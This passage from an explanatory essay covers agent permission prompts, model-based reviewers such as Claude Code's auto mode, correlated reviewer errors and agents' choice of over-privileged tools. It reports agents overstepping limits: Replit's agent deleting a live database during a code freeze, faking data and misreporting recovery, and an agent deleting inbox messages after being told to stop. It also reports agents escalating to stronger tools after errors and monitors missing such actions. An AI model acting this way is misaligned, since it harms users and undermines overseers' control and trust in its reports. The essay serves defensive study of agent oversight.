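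People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated day in which an agent proposed 18 actions, including seven that went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. They could also tell the actions apart. Of 34 participants, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

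These participants had some advantages over Claude Code's users. The prompts described each action in plain language, the whole study took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused. Even so, about 40% of the unrequested actions went ahead.

Another 35 participants set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions during the day. They blocked a smaller share of unrequested actions than the people who had decided on everything, by about 20 percentage points after adjustment. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, participants had explicitly approved 133. Yan doesn't establish why this group blocked less, and some of its members joined after the random assignment had ended.

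The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to Anthropic, experienced users approve automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more. Supervising this way can work well when the agent is editing files that the user can restore, but it would not have helped at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

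### Which actions are worth a prompt

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could do anything.

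*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. A clerk at the retailer who sees `refund(1184, 450)` may well approve it. She is more likely to notice a problem if the prompt reads "Refund $450 for a $45 kettle. You cannot reverse this payment."

Asking people for approval less often also helps, but only if the right questions remain. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a simulation in which each prompt makes a person more likely to approve the next one. The simulation assumes a rate at which people tire, and changing that rate changes which approval policy performs best.

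For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners were fairly comfortable granting limited, low-risk access, but more reluctant about destructive actions, privileged access and sensitive data. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approvals may come from fatigue, so software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. For example, if clerks have approved the last 200 large refunds, that alone isn't enough reason for the retailer to raise the agent's limit.

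A prompt is most useful when the action is rare, hard to undo, and depends on something a person can judge but a rule can't. The ten daily refunds above $100 fit this description, and reviewing them at $8 each costs the retailer $80 a day. Reviewing the 315 prompts a day that the reversibility software would have generated would cost $2,520 a day, and the clerks would probably soon stop reading them.

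### A second model as the reviewer

The main alternative in commercial products is to have another model review the agent's actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises the choice this gives users, between many prompts and an automatic reviewer over which they may have little control. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how one such reviewer works:

1. Reads, searches and edits inside the project folder go ahead without a review.
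2. For most other actions, the harness sends a second model the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's explanations and the tools' results, so that neither the agent's arguments nor an attacker's text can sway the reviewer.
3. The reviewing model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If it flags the action, it considers the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes a final decision.
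5. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the user.

The quick pass alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones, where the agent went further than the user had authorised. Adding the slower pass cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic's claim that auto mode catches roughly 83% of overeager actions is based on that miss rate. The false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff. The miss rate comes from about nine misses in only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

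In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the model would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

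The retailer can use these rates for a rough estimate. Suppose its agent makes four tool calls per ticket, or 292,000 a year, and one call in 1,000 is overeager. Without a reviewer, 292 overeager calls go through each year. With one, the number is about

$$292{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 0.17 \approx 50.$$

The miss rate is uncertain, so the number could be anywhere from 27 to 87. The reviewer would also block about 1,170 harmless calls a year, or three a day. Roughly five out of six blocks would be false alarms, because harmless calls are much more common than harmful ones. Auto mode's false alarms cause little disruption, since the agent usually finds another way.

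If all 50 missed calls were wrong refunds, a $100 limit per refund would cap the loss at $5,000 a year. Without a limit, any one could cost $2 million.

These rates may not carry over from coding to refunds, and they depend heavily on how clear the requests are. A customer who writes "please sort this out" gives the reviewer little information. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that placed authorised and unauthorised targets close together. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, or 81%. Some of these were never reviewed, but auto mode missed 70% even among the kinds of action it does review. These results are compatible with the 17%, because Anthropic's examples came from ordinary work.

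Auto mode has improved since the first tests. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to its paid testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default on several plans, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

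### Errors that coincide

A second model helps less if it finds the same cases hard as the first. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) gives figures for two agents that sorted the same cases. One was wrong 19.3% of the time and the other 19.7%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in

$$0.193 \times 0.197 \approx 3.8\%$$

of cases. In fact, both were wrong in 13.4%. When the first agent made a mistake, the second was wrong 69% of the time, so an operator who reviewed only their disagreements would have missed most of the first agent's errors.

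Using two different models helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors overlap more when they share a developer or base architecture. The errors of more accurate models also overlap more, so pairing the two best models doesn't make their errors independent. In one test in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), copies of Claude Opus all misread the same case 9.0% of the time, compared with 7.5% for a mixture of four Claude models, although the mixed models were less accurate individually. Mixing models removes errors peculiar to one model, but not errors on cases that are hard for all of them.

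Auto mode's 17% already includes this overlap, because Anthropic measured it on actions an agent had tried. If either model changes, the figure needs measuring again.

A person may not be an independent check, because the dangerous commands that got past the model also seem to have been harder for people to spot. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers blocked six of those. At their overall block rate of 13.6%, they would have blocked about 16.

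### The code freeze at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything. On the ninth day, according to Tom's Hardware, he discovered that it had deleted a live company database. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) records that the agent was explicitly told not to alter the code and that it also fabricated data. In a post quoted by The Stack, Lemkin asked how "anyone on planet earth" could "use it in production" if it ignored all orders.

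The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself. The OECD record lists the loss as permanent, which seems to be wrong. Lemkin therefore couldn't rely on what the agent said, either about leaving the database alone or about repairing the damage.

In a post reproduced by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible." To prevent another, Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones instead of relying on a firmer instruction. This meant that an agent working on a development database couldn't reach a live one. Replit also improved its tools for restoring data and added a planning mode in which users can discuss changes without putting live code at risk.

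An instruction to ask first can fail in the same way. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop. If the harness had held each deletion until she approved it, the agent couldn't have started deleting messages on its own.

Instructions are still worth writing. In the AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra, adding one sentence greatly reduced out-of-bounds attacks but didn't eliminate them. Instructions can also state rules that have no equivalent in a permission system. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that programmers write for Claude Code with the product's built-in controls. An automated classifier found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules, and manual checks suggest the true share is lower. A permission can block a particular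 file, but "never commit secrets" depends on what the file contains. The retailer's instruction to be honest about delivery dates also has no equivalent permission.

### Choosing a stronger tool than the task needs

An agent may also have several permitted ways to do a job, some far more powerful than others. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested which ones agents choose, using 544 simulated scenarios. Each had three ordinary tools and three with higher privileges, and any of the six could finish the task. In one scenario, the agent had to record an employee's new manager, and could either use the normal personnel system or bypass the checks by writing directly to the database. The ordinary tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection.

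Eleven models attempted the scenarios, with up to five turns for each. Six of them used a higher-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios while an untried ordinary tool was still available. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Errors made the models much more likely to choose a stronger tool. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only five scenarios, but it switched to one after trying a single ordinary tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. The PocketOS agent behaved similarly after its credentials problem. An operator who tests an agent only when every tool is working could easily miss this tendency.

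General safety training didn't reliably reduce models' unnecessary use of powerful tools. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training that taught them to refuse harmful requests, which is a different skill from choosing the narrower of two legitimate tools. The training did reduce harmful behaviour, with one model's score falling from 41.9% to 6.7%. But the same model's unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%, while the other model's fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%.

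They then trained small Qwen models for restraint. The models first learned from examples that compared the tools' privileges, then practised in simulation, with the highest reward for finishing with an ordinary tool and the largest penalty for using a powerful one straight away. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests hardly changed. A least-privilege instruction in the prompt also helped, but less once tools began to fail.

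These are large improvements, but Qwen3-8B still chose too powerful a tool in more than a quarter of scenarios after training. The training scenarios also followed the same design as the test, so the effect may be smaller in real work.

### Labelling each tool's privileges

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues tried a cheaper remedy on eight models. They added a note to each tool's description, such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10", and compared this with a least-privilege instruction. The software enforced neither. In their main test, the first call to each ordinary tool failed and a second call succeeded, so the agent never needed a stronger one. These are the results for the largest Qwen model they tested, Qwen3.5-397B:

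| Added to the prompt | Used a stronger tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a stronger tool at any point | Finished without a stronger tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels mostly delayed the use of unnecessarily powerful tools, as the second column of results shows, although the first column alone suggests they halved it. With labels alone, the model usually tried all three ordinary tools, got three errors, and then used a powerful tool. The instruction was to retry at the same privilege level, which was what the situation required. Combining labels with the instruction worked best for this model, but it still used an unnecessarily powerful tool in almost two out of five scenarios.

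The content of the labels mattered, since notes of the same length about each tool's response time didn't reduce any model's early use of powerful tools. In a smaller test, the labels kept most of their effect when 30% of their values were replaced by random numbers. An attacker who could rewrite the descriptions could presumably make a dangerous tool look safe, so the labels have to come from a source that the agent's input can't change.

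Restraint can also stop an agent from doing its job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but without an instruction it finished only 19.9% of the scenarios. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Stopping is safe when the task is a refund, but a clerk then has to finish the ticket. None of the eight models is from the newest generation, so the exact rates may already be out of date.

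Parkinson and colleagues describe visible privileges as a complement to enforcement, not a replacement. If the support agent never needs a tool that can search every customer's orders, the retailer should remove the tool, since a label would only discourage its use. Labels make more sense for a coding agent that sometimes has a good reason to use an administrator's tool.

### Whether the model counts as a control

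Some security engineers refuse to treat anything inside the model as a control. Rittenhouse and Johnson take this view of system prompts, and Jer Crane came to it after losing his database. They are right about the worst case, so when the retailer calculates the most it could lose, it should assume that the model shows no restraint.

The worst-case analysis should be almost as strict about human approval as about the model's own restraint. If the harness holds refunds above $100 until a clerk approves them, the agent can't pay them by itself. But the clerk may approve a bad one, so the worst case includes every refund she can approve. A daily limit enforced by the payment system would also limit the losses from her mistakes.

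Anthropic agrees that protection in the model can't stand alone, but holds that it has to "pick up the slack" where no outer limit is available. This is true of the many choices that remain within the limits. The retailer can't use a payment rule to establish whether the kettle was really cracked, or a permission system to check whether an email is kind or its promises are true. It depends on the model for those decisions, perhaps with a second model to review the result, so a better model is worth having.

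The difficult cases are those with no outer limit on the agent's actions and a potential loss the operator couldn't bear. One example is a coding agent with a shell and an administrator's token for the live system. A reviewer that catches 83% of overeager actions, or even 99%, would still let one through if the agent worked for long enough. The operator should take the token away and have a person make any changes that require it.
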